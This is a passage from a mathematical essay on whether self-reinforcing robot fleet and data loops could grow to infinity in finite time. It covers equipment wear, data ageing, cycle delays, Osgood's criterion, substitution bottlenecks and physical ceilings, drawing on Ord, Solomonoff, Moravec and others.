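Here m = 1, so without wear any positive p leads to a blowup. With wear, the fleet shrinks until the archive reaches a critical size Dc, where s Dc^p = d and each robot builds just enough to replace itself. A blowup therefore requires the fleet to survive until the archive reaches Dc.

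Dividing the first equation by the second gives dF/dD = s D^p − d. Integrating from an empty archive to Dc shows that the fleet loses d Dc − s Dc^(p+1)/(p+1) robots along the way. Since s Dc^p = d, the smallest fleet that can take off is

d Dc p/(p+1)

With p = 0.5, wear of 20% a year and a Dc of 300,000 robot-years, the smallest fleet that can take off is 0.2 × 300,000 × 1/3 = 20,000 robots. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured Dc. The table shows what happens from several starting points.

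| Starting fleet | Smallest size it shrinks to | Year of smallest size | Year of blowup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | dies out | – | never |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 35 | 99 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 12 | 47 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 4 | 23 |

The fleet of 15,000 stops learning at about 136,000 robot-years, less than half of what it needs. The fleet of 25,000 succeeds in theory, but it shrinks for 35 years before it starts to grow, and few owners would wait that long.

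### Outside money and borrowed data

Outside money can replace the missing robots. The equations require the starting fleet plus all the robots bought with outside money before the archive reaches Dc to exceed 20,000. The timing of the purchases does not affect this total. Investors must buy 20,000 replacements over 300 years to keep the fleet at 1,000 robots, or the same number over three years to keep it at 100,000. The larger fleet costs more at the start, but it wears out no more robots per robot-year of data.

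Borrowed data, such as simulation, video of people at work, or records of people steering robots remotely, lowers the minimum fleet because the archive starts out larger. If the borrowed data is worth a quarter of Dc, the minimum falls by half, to 10,000 robots. If it is worth half of Dc, the minimum is about 4,100. The first data helps most because each robot replaces the smallest part of its own wear when the archive is smallest. In the model, a steady supply of outside data removes the minimum, since the archive will pass Dc whatever the fleet does, provided a few robots remain to start again.

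It is hard to know how much an hour of video helps a robot learn. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that one robot would need about 70,000 years to collect as much useful data as went into the language model Llama 2. It then assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every robot-year, divides the 70,000 years by ten twice, and concludes that 1,000 robots could finish in 0.7 years. Dividing twice assumes that the two sources multiply each other's value. If their value only adds up, each robot-year comes with twenty years of other data, and 1,000 robots would need 3.3 years.

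In this example, dividing by 100 would lower the minimum fleet from 20,000 to 200, and dividing by 21 would lower it to about 950. The post also raises the possibility that the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object, in which case video would help little and the minimum would stay close to 20,000.

### How long robots last

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, estimates the number of industrial robots in use by assuming that each works for 12 years. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, reports that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a life closer to 15 years. He considers the five or six years used in German and US tax rules too short, but expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five. A life of 12 to 15 years implies a d of about 7% to 8% a year for conventional arms, and a life under five years implies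 more than 20% for low-cost ones.

Robotaxis probably fall in between. Washington's *I Rode In A Waymo 2021 Jaguar I-Pace With 242,000 Miles* describes a car still carrying passengers after more than four years at an average of 137 miles a day. This is a single car that survived, so it may not be typical. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving vehicles, has designed a driverless light truck to last 600,000 km or 20,000 hours, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. At the Waymo's 137 miles a day, 600,000 km would take seven and a half years.

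Owners often replace machines before they fail. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, retired its Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which had been on the road since 2016, in favour of the Jaguar I-Pace, 9to5Google reported. It plans to retire some of the Jaguars in 2026 and replace them with newer models meant to cut costs, according to the Star-Telegram's *Some of Waymo's swanky Jaguars will retire*. In *A second life for EV batteries, clean energy for communities* (2026), Waymo says its maintenance programme has significantly lengthened vehicle lives but gives no figure in years.

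A constant loss rate d also misstates losses when robots have a fixed life. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) puts the world stock at 4,663,698 in 2024, up 9%, after about 537,000 installations. These figures imply that only 3% to 4% of the stock retired that year, less than half of what a constant one-twelfth would give, because the retiring robots were installed 12 years earlier, when sales were much lower. A constant d can also understate losses. If a fleet is bought all at once and every robot lasts exactly five years, none retires for five years and then all of them do.

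### How fast robot data ages

No source reviewed here gives a yearly rate at which robot data loses value. The nearest evidence comes from transferring data or skills between machines. Transfer is a problem even within one fleet because, as *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points out, motors wear, sensors drift, engineers recalibrate controllers, and each hardware generation brings a new design.

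Data remains useful after small changes to the robot. *FeasibleCap* (2026) tested a system that guides people recording demonstrations to stay within what a chosen robot arm can do. Demonstrations recorded for one seven-jointed arm succeeded on another in seven of ten attempts, compared with eight of ten for demonstrations recorded for the second arm. With ten attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

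After a hardware upgrade, the value of old data depends on how good the new robot already is. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) compared control software trained only on the upgraded robot's data with software trained on old and new data together. While the new robot did badly with only its own data, adding the old data gave no measurable benefit. Once it had 15.6 hours of good demonstrations and succeeded 23.3% of the time, adding 17 hours of old data raised success to 86.7%. The benefit shrank as the new robot improved further. An upgrade can make old data useless for a while and then very valuable, which a steady loss rate d2 does not capture.

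Larger changes to a robot's body cause greater losses. In *RESET* (2026), robots store skills as programs and revise them after practice in simulation. The programs for five of eight tasks worked without change on a similar pair of arms, with success rates of 94% to 100%. On two very different robots, one of them the Unitree G1 humanoid, almost nothing worked at first. After practice, their success rates averaged 80% and 77%, so robots can recover lost skills, but only through new experience.

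Companies report smoother transfers. Waymo says its sixth-generation system was built on nearly 200 million driverless miles, although it has 42% fewer sensors than the fifth, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says its software moved from a Peterbilt to a Volvo truck with no new data. Neither company has published a comparison showing how much the old data contributed. Driving may also be an easy case, because a vehicle avoids contact with objects. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, warns that success rates alone don't show the work of matching a new robot's controller, keeping stable contact and recovering safely from failures.

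### Which loss matters more

If data ages in the loop that builds itself, so that D' = F − d2 D, the saddle lies at a fleet of d2 Dc. The smallest starting fleet is larger, because it shrinks to d2 Dc just as the archive reaches Dc. The table gives this starting fleet for an empty archive, with s unchanged and p = 0.5. The figures for ageing data come from solving the equations numerically.

| Yearly loss of data value | Robots wear out at 10% a year | Robots wear out at 20% a year |
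|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 11,500 | 60,000 |
| 20% | 19,000 | 92,000 |

Doubling wear makes the smallest fleet that can take off five to eight times as large, because fewer robots survive to gather data and the archive must be four times as large before production covers wear. Doubling the loss of data from 10% to 20% raises the minimum by only 50% to 70%, but going from no loss to 10% at least triples it.

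For vehicles and factory arms, wear is therefore likely to matter more than outdated data. Wear affects all of these machines, at roughly 7% to 20% a year on the available evidence, while much of their data seems to stay useful after a change of model. If a new generation arrived every five years and 90% of the data's value carried over, the data would lose only about 2% of its value a year.

Humanoid robots could be different. Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware* finds that their motors, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industrial requirements for service life, so wear is probably high. Their designs are also still changing. If a new design came out every year and each one halved the archive's value, data would age at a continuous rate of about 70% a year. With 20% wear, the minimum fleet in the example would then exceed 220,000 robots, and ageing data would be a larger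 obstacle than wear.

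## Building and training delays

The equations so far assume that new data immediately improves the robots being built. In practice, robots take time to gather data, and engineers need time to label it, train new control software, and test the software before release. Companies also need time to build factories and to make and deliver robots. The *cycle time* is the time for one pass around this loop. If it has a fixed minimum, however short, growth can become extremely fast but cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

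### How long the stages take

The quickest stages take hours. The robot in the university library took an hour and a half to collect the data behind most of its improvement, and software labelled the data by checking book titles against the catalogue.

Training can take much longer. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the main training phase of the most powerful AI systems takes several months of continuous computing in large data centres. Robot makers mostly train smaller networks, so they probably need less time.

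Testing takes longer when failures are rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, testers need about three million robot-hours without a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take four months, and 100,000 robots would take 30 hours.

Hardware is slowest. Waymo will have changed vehicle twice in about ten years. New factories and mines also take years to build.

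### Why a fixed delay rules out a blowup

Suppose that robot production depends on the data stock as it stood τ years ago:

F'(t) = D(t − τ)^p

D'(t) = F(t)^q

For the next τ years, the factory works from data that already exists. That amount is finite, so the factory builds a finite number of robots, and they gather a finite amount of data. The same argument applies to the following τ years, and so on. Any future date is finitely many such intervals away, so the stocks of robots and data are finite on every date. This argument, called the method of steps, works for any p and q, and for a delay that varies, as long as the delay never falls below some fixed positive length.

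One delayed link prevents a blowup in a single loop, whichever link it is. If new records also take σ years to enter the archive, shifting the archive's dates by τ years combines the two delays into a single delay of τ + σ. Cutting a month from training therefore has the same effect as cutting a month from shipping.

A system with several loops needs a more careful test. Take the exponent matrix and replace every exponent that belongs to a delayed link with zero. Over an interval as long as the shortest delay, the delayed stocks only multiply the remaining equations by known, finite factors. The eigenvalue test from the section on several loops then applies to what is left. If the matrix of undelayed links has no eigenvalue above one, no stock can reach infinity during the interval, or during any later one. If it has an eigenvalue above one, the undelayed links can explode by themselves and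 the delays elsewhere cannot stop them. (This assumes that the delayed exponents are positive and that nothing wears out, so the delayed factors never shrink. If the undelayed links fall into separate groups, each group needs its own test.)

Suppose the fleet helps to build itself, with F' = F^m D^(bc), and only the data takes time to have an effect. The largest eigenvalue of the undelayed matrix is then m, so the fleet blows up only if m > 1. Without the delay, the condition is m + abc > 1, which is much easier to meet. At m = 1, the delayed fleet grows as a tower of exponentials that gains one more exponential with each cycle, but it remains finite at every date.

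Every real link has some minimum delay, since a robot cannot help build another before it has been assembled. No physical loop can therefore follow the equations all the way to infinity. The practical question is how much the delays slow the growth before that point.

### One cycle a year

Take a loop with abc = 1.5 in which each year's fleet gathers the data for the next year's fleet, after which the old robots and their data are both useless. The fleet then follows

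F(n+1) = F(n)^1.5

if we choose units in which a fleet of 1 exactly reproduces itself. A fleet of 0.5 shrinks to 0.35 and eventually dies out. A fleet of 2 grows to 2.8 after one cycle, 10 after three, 193 after five and about 2 × 10^17 after ten.

The logarithm of the fleet rises by half every year, so the fleet grows as an exponential of an exponential. Its growth rate rises without limit, but the fleet is finite at every date. In the tenth year it doubles about 19 times, or once every 19 days. The cycle still takes a whole year, but each batch of robots is far larger than the last.

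If the unit is a single robot, this fleet has nearly 30 million robots for every person on Earth after ten years. Land, metal or demand would have stopped its growth long before then. So a proof that the fleet is finite on every date doesn't rule out growth fast enough to worry about.

### Cycles that become shorter

Ord asks what happens if each cycle can be shorter than the one before. He works with capability A, which rises in steps:

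A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Cycle number n takes a time T(n), which he calls the generation time. The model is a difference equation (a rule that gives each value from the one before) set in ordinary time. His theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The cycle times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

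The proof has three cases. If the cycle times have an infinite sum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A is bounded. If the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and A exceeds every finite level by then.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In Ord's first example, every cycle multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth cycle takes 1/n of the first cycle's time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so there is no blowup, even though A grows extremely fast with each cycle. In his second example, the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 of the first cycle's time. Those times have a finite sum, and A blows up.

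The second case is also a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast. If the first cycle takes a year, the blowup comes after about 100 years. After 60 years, A has gained less than 100 units, but the loop must already have completed more than 10^39 cycles.

In the ten-year example with n = 1.2, where the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, the cycle times do have a finite sum if each cycle doubles the fleet. The twentieth cycle would then have to take five weeks and the thirtieth less than nine days, including any training, testing and manufacturing. If the cycle time stopped falling at any point, the fleet would no longer reach infinity in finite time. Ord concludes that such loops normally grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity, which was a narrow exception in the equations without delays.

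### The older models of Solomonoff and Moravec

The idea that each generation of machines could shorten the next is much older. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines that do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

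c' = R x

x' = A c x

The constant A is set so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when c = 1. If c reaches 2, it doubles every two years. Ord's retelling simplifies this into a series of doubling times, each half as long as the last, but Solomonoff's own version has no separate generations.

Dividing one equation by the other, as with the robot loop, gives c' = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gives times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 was realistic, which meant spending $10 million a year when machines equal to the whole community would cost $100 million.

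He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, though not to infinity. Even that is a lot to expect, because at c = 100 the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks. Every earlier improvement of that kind had depended on new hardware, such as transistors and integrated circuits.

The exponent matrix of this model has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.62. If better research took even a month to affect the price of computing, the matrix of undelayed effects would have rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), and its largest eigenvalue would be exactly one. Solomonoff's model would then no longer reach infinity at a finite date.

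The roboticist Hans Moravec built a similar model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers. Moravec assumed that each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people alone add to knowledge, at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as computer speeds had done for decades. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate equal to their speed (W' = V), and V reaches infinity at a finite date.

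Moravec then called his assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions. If V is proportional to W, growth is only exponential. If V is proportional to W², for example because knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, growth again reaches infinity in finite time.

Suppose the nth generation of computers is n times as fast as the first and designs its successor in 1/n of the time. The design times add up to infinity, so speed does not become infinite in finite time. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast and takes 1/n² of the time, the sum is finite. If the first design takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years.

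Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduces all this to the single-stock equation, which blows up in finite time for any exponent above one. He also found growth laws slightly faster than linear that never blow up. The next section covers this boundary.

In all of these models, only the machines' speed limits how quickly the next generation arrives. That is a fairly natural assumption for research done on a computer, but a poor one for robots, which have to be physically built.

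### What could shrink in a robot loop

More machines can shorten any stage whose work can be divided among them. A larger fleet collects a million hours of data sooner. It also completes a long reliability test sooner, although the test requires more robot hours as robots become more reliable. If the required hours rise in proportion to the time between failures, testing still speeds up as long as the fleet grows faster than that time.

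Training runs may also get shorter. In Forethought's example, runs initially take two months, and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. Developers could use a factor of three to shorten the runs and the remaining factor of ten to train larger systems. Forethought argues that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, so retraining would delay an explosion in AI software without preventing it.

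Forethought's rough note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the explosion would take about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Ord finds it much more likely that training time would stop falling at some length above zero, which would end the acceleration.

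Other stages can't be shortened by doing more work in parallel. If a gearbox fault appears only after 2,000 hours of running, testers need 83 days to find it, however many gearboxes they run. Engineers have to wait for winter to collect data on how a delivery robot handles icy streets. Ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and concrete takes weeks to cure. A company can plan so that some of these waits overlap, and it can build a factory before it needs one, at the risk of building the wrong one. But it is hard to see how the time from a new robot design to a working fleet could fall to a few days.

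Software updates could avoid this delay, because a company can send better software to robots already in service. The fast part of the loop would then run from data to capability and back to data, without a factory. If more capable robots collect proportionally more data, D' is proportional to F D^b. With a fixed fleet, the data stock grows to infinity in finite time only if b exceeds one. With b = 0.5, it grows as the square of time until new robots arrive. Ord makes a similar point about AI research, where a loop can take decades if it involves a new way of printing chips, or seconds if it involves rewriting the software around a model. He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly because they improve only a small part of the whole.

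### From slow exponential to fast exponential

A minimum cycle time changes the likely shape of the whole path. Ord describes it in phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a modest rate.
2. Machines take over more of the work and the cycle becomes shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycle reaches its minimum length. If each cycle still improves capability by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
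4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each cycle enlarges a robot fleet by half. If the cycle shortens from a year to a minimum of three months, the fleet's annual growth rises from 1.5-fold to about fivefold. Ord's third phase depends on the gain per cycle staying constant, which he finds plausible but does not prove. If the gain per cycle kept rising, as in the fleet that follows F(n+1) = F(n)^1.5, growth would continue to accelerate even at the minimum cycle time.

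The time it takes to make a robot limits growth in a similar way when robots build robots. Suppose each robot starts s new ones a year and each takes τ years to finish. The fleet then grows exponentially at the rate g that satisfies

g e^(gτ) = s

If each robot starts s = 0.5 new robots a year and there is no delay, the fleet's continuous growth rate is 50% a year. If a robot takes a year to finish, the rate is 35%. If each robot instead starts 100 others a year, 200 times as many, the growth rate without a delay also rises 200-fold. With a one-year delay, it rises less than tenfold, to about 340% a year, which multiplies the fleet by about 30 each year. Once the delay is longer than the doubling time, shortening the delay speeds up growth far more than making robots more productive.

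### When the continuous model is good enough

The usual defence of the continuous equations is that small steps hardly matter. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel 30 metres, so the volume rises in steps, but a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) likewise defends models that reach infinity as descriptions of growth well before the date at which they become infinite.

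The table shows how delays affect the ten-year example, in which a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 3 and the fleet grows at 50% a year today. It compares the original version with two in which production responds to the data stock as it was a month or a year earlier. All three start at the same growth rate with the same history, because a forecaster would set the constants to match the growth already observed. The figures for the two delayed versions come from approximate solutions of their equations.

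| Delay | Fleet after 5 years | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow 100,000-fold | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 7 years 6 months | 9 years | 10 years |
| One month | 30 | 7 years 8 months | 9 years 4 months | never |
| One year | 21 | 8 years 11 months | 11 years 9 months | never |

With a delay of one month, the continuous model is very accurate for most of the path. When the fleet has grown a thousandfold and is doubling every four months, the model is off by two months. It starts to fail in the ninth and tenth years, when the doubling time falls to seven weeks and below. The date it gives for reaching infinity is wrong, but a planner who used the model to prepare for a 100,000-fold increase would be only four months early.

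With a delay of one year, the continuous model is unreliable from the start, because a fleet growing at 50% a year doubles every 1.4 years, which is not much longer than the delay. After five years the model overstates the fleet by 50%. After ten years, when the continuous model has no finite value, the delayed fleet is about 4,600 times its starting size and growing at roughly 150% a year.

A loop that runs mainly through software updates might be close to the one-month case. A loop that depends on new robot designs and factories is closer to the one-year case, and Waymo's changes of vehicle suggest that each cycle could take several years.

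## Exponents that fall as the system grows, and limits on size

Delays keep the loop from reaching infinity even if its exponents stay constant, but the exponents probably change as the system grows. Exponents measured on a fleet of 100,000 robots apply to fleets of roughly that size, and the same company might find much weaker responses at ten million. Whether the equations reach infinity in finite time depends on the exponents at very large sizes, which can't be measured on any present fleet.

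### Osgood's test

The integral that Ord uses to test for a blowup works for any single stock whose growth rate is a positive function of its size, x' = f(x). It adds up the time dx/f(x) that each small gain takes:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to ∞

The stock blows up exactly when this time is finite. This is Osgood's criterion, which William Osgood published in 1898. For f(x) = kx^n with n above one, the integral gives the earlier formula, 1/((n − 1)g0).

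The stock always takes a finite time to reach any given size, so whether the total time is infinite depends only on the part of the integral beyond that size. Suppose a loop starts growing at 50% a year, with n = 0.8 until it has grown a thousandfold and n = 1.2 from then on. Its growth rate falls for the first 30 years, and it blows up after 70. A loop with the same starting growth rate and the exponents in reverse order never blows up, but it grows a millionfold in 15 years.

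A quicker version of the test uses the exponent at each size x, which is the percentage rise in f when x rises by 1%. If this exponent stays above some fixed number greater than one, such as 1.05, at all large sizes, the stock blows up. If it stays at or below one, the stock does not blow up. This version doesn't settle the case where the exponent always exceeds one but approaches it as x grows.

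*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) extends the test to growth laws of the form x' = a(t) f(x), where a(t) changes over time. The stock blows up only if the integral of 1/f is smaller than the total of a(t) over all future time. The same condition applies to the earlier loop with 20% wear, whose losses left it only 25 years' worth of growth in total.

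### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The standard example of the hard case is

x' = k x log x

Substituting y = log x turns x' = kx log x into y' = ky, so the stock x grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at any finite time. Osgood's integral gives the same result, because 1/(x log x) integrates to log(log x), which has no upper limit, although it rises very slowly, from 2.4 at x = 100,000 to 3.1 at x = 10 billion.

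Suppose a fleet of x robots follows this law, starting with 100,000 robots and a growth rate of 50% a year. The growth rate is proportional to log x, which doubles between 100,000 and ten billion, so the fleet is growing at 100% a year when it reaches ten billion. It reaches that size in 16 years, compared with 23 years for a steady exponential and nine for a constant exponent of n = 1.2. The exponent at each size is 1 + 1/log x, which falls from 1.09 to 1.04 over this range. Although the exponent is above one at every size, the fleet does not become infinite in finite time.

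A robot loop could easily end up here. Suppose the fleet builds itself (m = 1) and each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount to capability:

F' = k F log D

D' = F

Dividing the equations and integrating gives F = k(D log D − D) plus a constant, so the data stock follows the x log x law at large sizes. The exponent b is 1/log D, which is positive at every size, so the condition m + abc > 1 always holds, but the fleet never becomes infinite. In the model economy of Farboodi and colleagues, any positive data exponent was enough for an explosion only because the exponent stayed fixed as the data grew.

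Ord gives a similar case for AI research, in which weak spillovers between researchers make each one's contribution grow with the logarithm of their number. He later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had preferred this law because it avoids infinity. Ord still thinks the conditions for it are narrow, since any duplication of work or shortage of new ideas would push growth below it. He also warns that a rising growth rate does not by itself imply infinite growth in finite time. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept to that pattern, would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

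The number of stocks matters close to this boundary, although it made no difference to the product condition. Under the single-stock law x' = x(log x)², x reaches infinity in finite time. But the basic loop with F' = D(log D)² and D' = F never blows up, because the conserved relation makes D' approximately D log D.

Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, extends Osgood's test to equations in which a stock responds to a fading memory of its own past. In robot terms, this is a fleet that never wears out and learns from an archive that steadily loses value. As in the earlier loop without wear, a fixed power above one is still enough for a blowup. If production rises only as D log D, Ichida's necessary condition rules a blowup out. (The fading memory is a delay of a kind, but part of each record takes effect at once, so it does not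 prevent a blowup as a fixed delay does.)

### What a more reliable robot is worth

The exponent c is perhaps the most likely to fall, because the value of better robots depends on what limits their output. Suppose the share of tasks a robot gets wrong falls as D^(−b) with b = 0.5, so that a hundred times as much data cuts errors by a factor of ten.

If the robots work alone, useful output is proportional to the success rate. Cutting errors from 20% to 2% raises output from 80 to 98 successful tasks per hundred, a gain of 22.5%. Eliminating all the remaining errors would add only about 2% more. The product bc therefore falls towards zero even though errors keep falling at the same rate.

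If people have to deal with the failures, the gains are much larger for a while. The table uses illustrative figures in which each robot attempts 100 tasks an hour, a person takes three minutes to fix each failure, and an hour costs $10 for the robot and $30 for the person.

| Data stock | Error rate | Robots per supervisor | Cost per task | Supervision's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 40 cents | 75% |
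| 100 | 2% | 10 | 13 cents | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 10.3 cents | 3% |

Here capability is best measured as C = 1/error, because the number of robots that one person can supervise is proportional to it. If supervisors are the scarce input, output is proportional to C too. Once there are more than enough supervisors, the robots' own cost and speed limit output. A 1% rise in C cuts the cost of a task by 1% times supervision's share of that cost. If robot production rises in proportion to the work that a dollar buys, c equals that share, which is 0.75 at the start, 0.23 after the first hundredfold increase in data and 0.03 after the second.

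An engineer who measured c during the first stage would see a strong loop and might reasonably expect it to continue. The reciprocal-of-error assumption in *Data-Driven Automation* likewise fits a business whose main cost is correcting mistakes only until mistakes become rare.

Regulation could keep human supervision scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu consider laws that would bar AI from working in places such as hospitals without adequate supervision. If a law allowed each person to supervise at most ten robots, the fleet could never exceed ten times the number of supervisors, however reliable the robots became.

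A blowup in mean time between failures can be harmless. If a robot fails ten times in every thousand hours of work and engineers remove two of those failures each year, its mean time between failures rises from 100 hours today to 125 after one year, 250 after three, 500 after four and infinity after five. Capability M, measured this way, follows M' = 0.002 M², the single-stock equation with n = 2. Measured instead as the share of hours without a failure, capability rises steadily from 99% to 100%.

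Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. If one of them blows up in finite time, so does the other. Capability and its logarithm are similar, but mean time between failures and the success rate are not. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability. Ord groups this measure with mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested, but would not show that the system could do everything else.

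### Inputs that robots cannot replace

The own-returns exponent m also depends on size, because the fleet's share of output changes as robots multiply. Whether m rises or falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily producers can swap one input for another. If the elasticity is above one, robots account for a growing share of output and m rises towards one, which makes a blowup easier. If it is below one, m falls because robots need the other inputs beside them.

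Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and robots account for 80% of output today. Measure the fleet F in multiples of its present size, and let the other inputs, such as engineers and land, stay fixed. With capability held constant, production relative to today is then

1/(0.8/F + 0.2)

and m = 4/(4 + F). It is 0.8 today, 0.5 when the fleet has quadrupled and 0.04 when the fleet has grown a hundredfold. However many robots there are, production can't rise more than fivefold unless capability improves.

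In a loop with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, where capability multiplies the output of all inputs, a fleet growing at 50% a year on its limiting path grows to infinity in ten years if m stays at 0.8. If m falls as above, m + abc drops below one as soon as the fleet quadruples, in the third year. In a numerical solution, the growth rate peaks at 56% a year after a little more than two years. After five years the fleet is 14 times its starting size, compared with 32 times if m had stayed at 0.8. After ten years it is 84 times its starting size and growing at 28% a year. It then approaches growth in proportion to the cube of time, as in a loop with no own returns.

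Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the American economy, all below one. The range sounds narrow, but it covers very different futures. In their model, people who lose tasks to machines move to the remaining tasks. If machine work on the automated tasks becomes almost free, total output can rise by a factor of up to

f^(−1/(1−σ))

where f is the share of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity. With f = 10%, the limit is about 66-fold at an elasticity of 0.45 and about 50 million-fold at 0.87. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that assuming unlimited machine work exaggerates the result when the elasticity is near one. If machines added only nine times the existing input on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

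These estimates come from an economy in which most capital cannot do a person's job. A robot that can do the whole job replaces the worker, even if today's machines are poor substitutes. The bottleneck then consists only of tasks that no robot can do, and the question is how quickly the number of those tasks falls.

As Davidson and colleagues found, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

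The formula above gives a rough idea of how fast automation would have to be for a robot fleet. Suppose σ = 0.5, so that the limit on output is proportional to 1/f². If machines take over 10% of the remaining human tasks each year, the limit rises by 20% a year, which is rapid but only exponential. To keep m at 0.8, automation has to speed up with the fleet. Each 1% of fleet growth must remove 0.4% of the remaining human tasks, so about a quarter of them must go every time the fleet doubles. On the ten-year path to blowup, machines would have to take over three-quarters of the remaining tasks in the first five years, and the rest ever faster after that. If people keep a small set of tasks permanently, f stops falling and m drops again.

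### Ceilings on materials, energy, sites and demand

Some limits apply to the fleet as a whole. Amazon's warehouses hold roughly 3,000 robots each on average, so a fleet of ten billion would need about three million such warehouses. If each robot averaged 500 watts, the fleet would use five trillion watts, a substantial share of the energy people now consume. Sunlight could supply far more, but the panels and power lines would have to be built first.

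Computing is another limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated human workers. At that rate, ten billion robots with human-level software would have needed about a hundred times the hardware that existed then. But robots may need much less computing than a human brain does, and the stock of hardware has been growing quickly.

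Ord distinguishes limits on size from limits on speed, and a shortage of materials can impose either. If the total supply of some metal is fixed, the fleet stops growing when the metal runs out. If mines can deliver only a fixed amount a year, the fleet grows linearly, and it too levels off if robots wear out. For example, if production is limited to 100 million robots a year and each robot lasts ten years, the fleet can reach one billion at most.

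Demand is harder to judge. When a 1% cut in the price of robot work raises the amount of work bought by ε%, m is 1 − 1/ε if earnings pay for new robots. The most valuable uses probably come first, so ε may fall as robots spread. If ε reaches one, extra robots no longer raise total earnings and m is zero, and if it falls further, they reduce total earnings. Erdil and Besiroglu give a reason to expect plenty of demand before that point. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standards of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over, even without new kinds of goods. Robots could meet much of this demand only if they can provide personal services as well as manufacture goods.

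Jafari and colleagues derive a mathematical ceiling for AI systems from limits on electrical power, cooling and data transfer. In their model, capability I can grow no faster than Φ(I) times the rate at which the hardware processes information, where Φ measures how much each unit of processing adds at a given level of capability. If power is limited, the processing rate is too. Osgood's test then rules out a blowup, provided that Φ rises no faster than in proportion to I. If Φ rose as the square of I, a power cap alone would not prevent a blowup in these equations.

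### How much acceleration fits under a ceiling

Under any ceiling on size, a loop has only so much room in which to speed up. For x' = kx^n the growth rate is proportional to x^(n−1), so between two sizes it changes by a factor of

(size ratio)^(n−1)

When a fleet grows 100,000-fold, from 100,000 to ten billion robots, its growth rate with n = 1.2 rises by a factor of 100,000^0.2 = 10, from 50% to 500% a year. With n = 1.05, it rises only to 89%.

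| n | Speed-up over 100-fold growth | Speed-up over 100,000-fold growth | Growth needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 10^20-fold |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10^10-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 10 | 100,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 10 | 316 | 100-fold |

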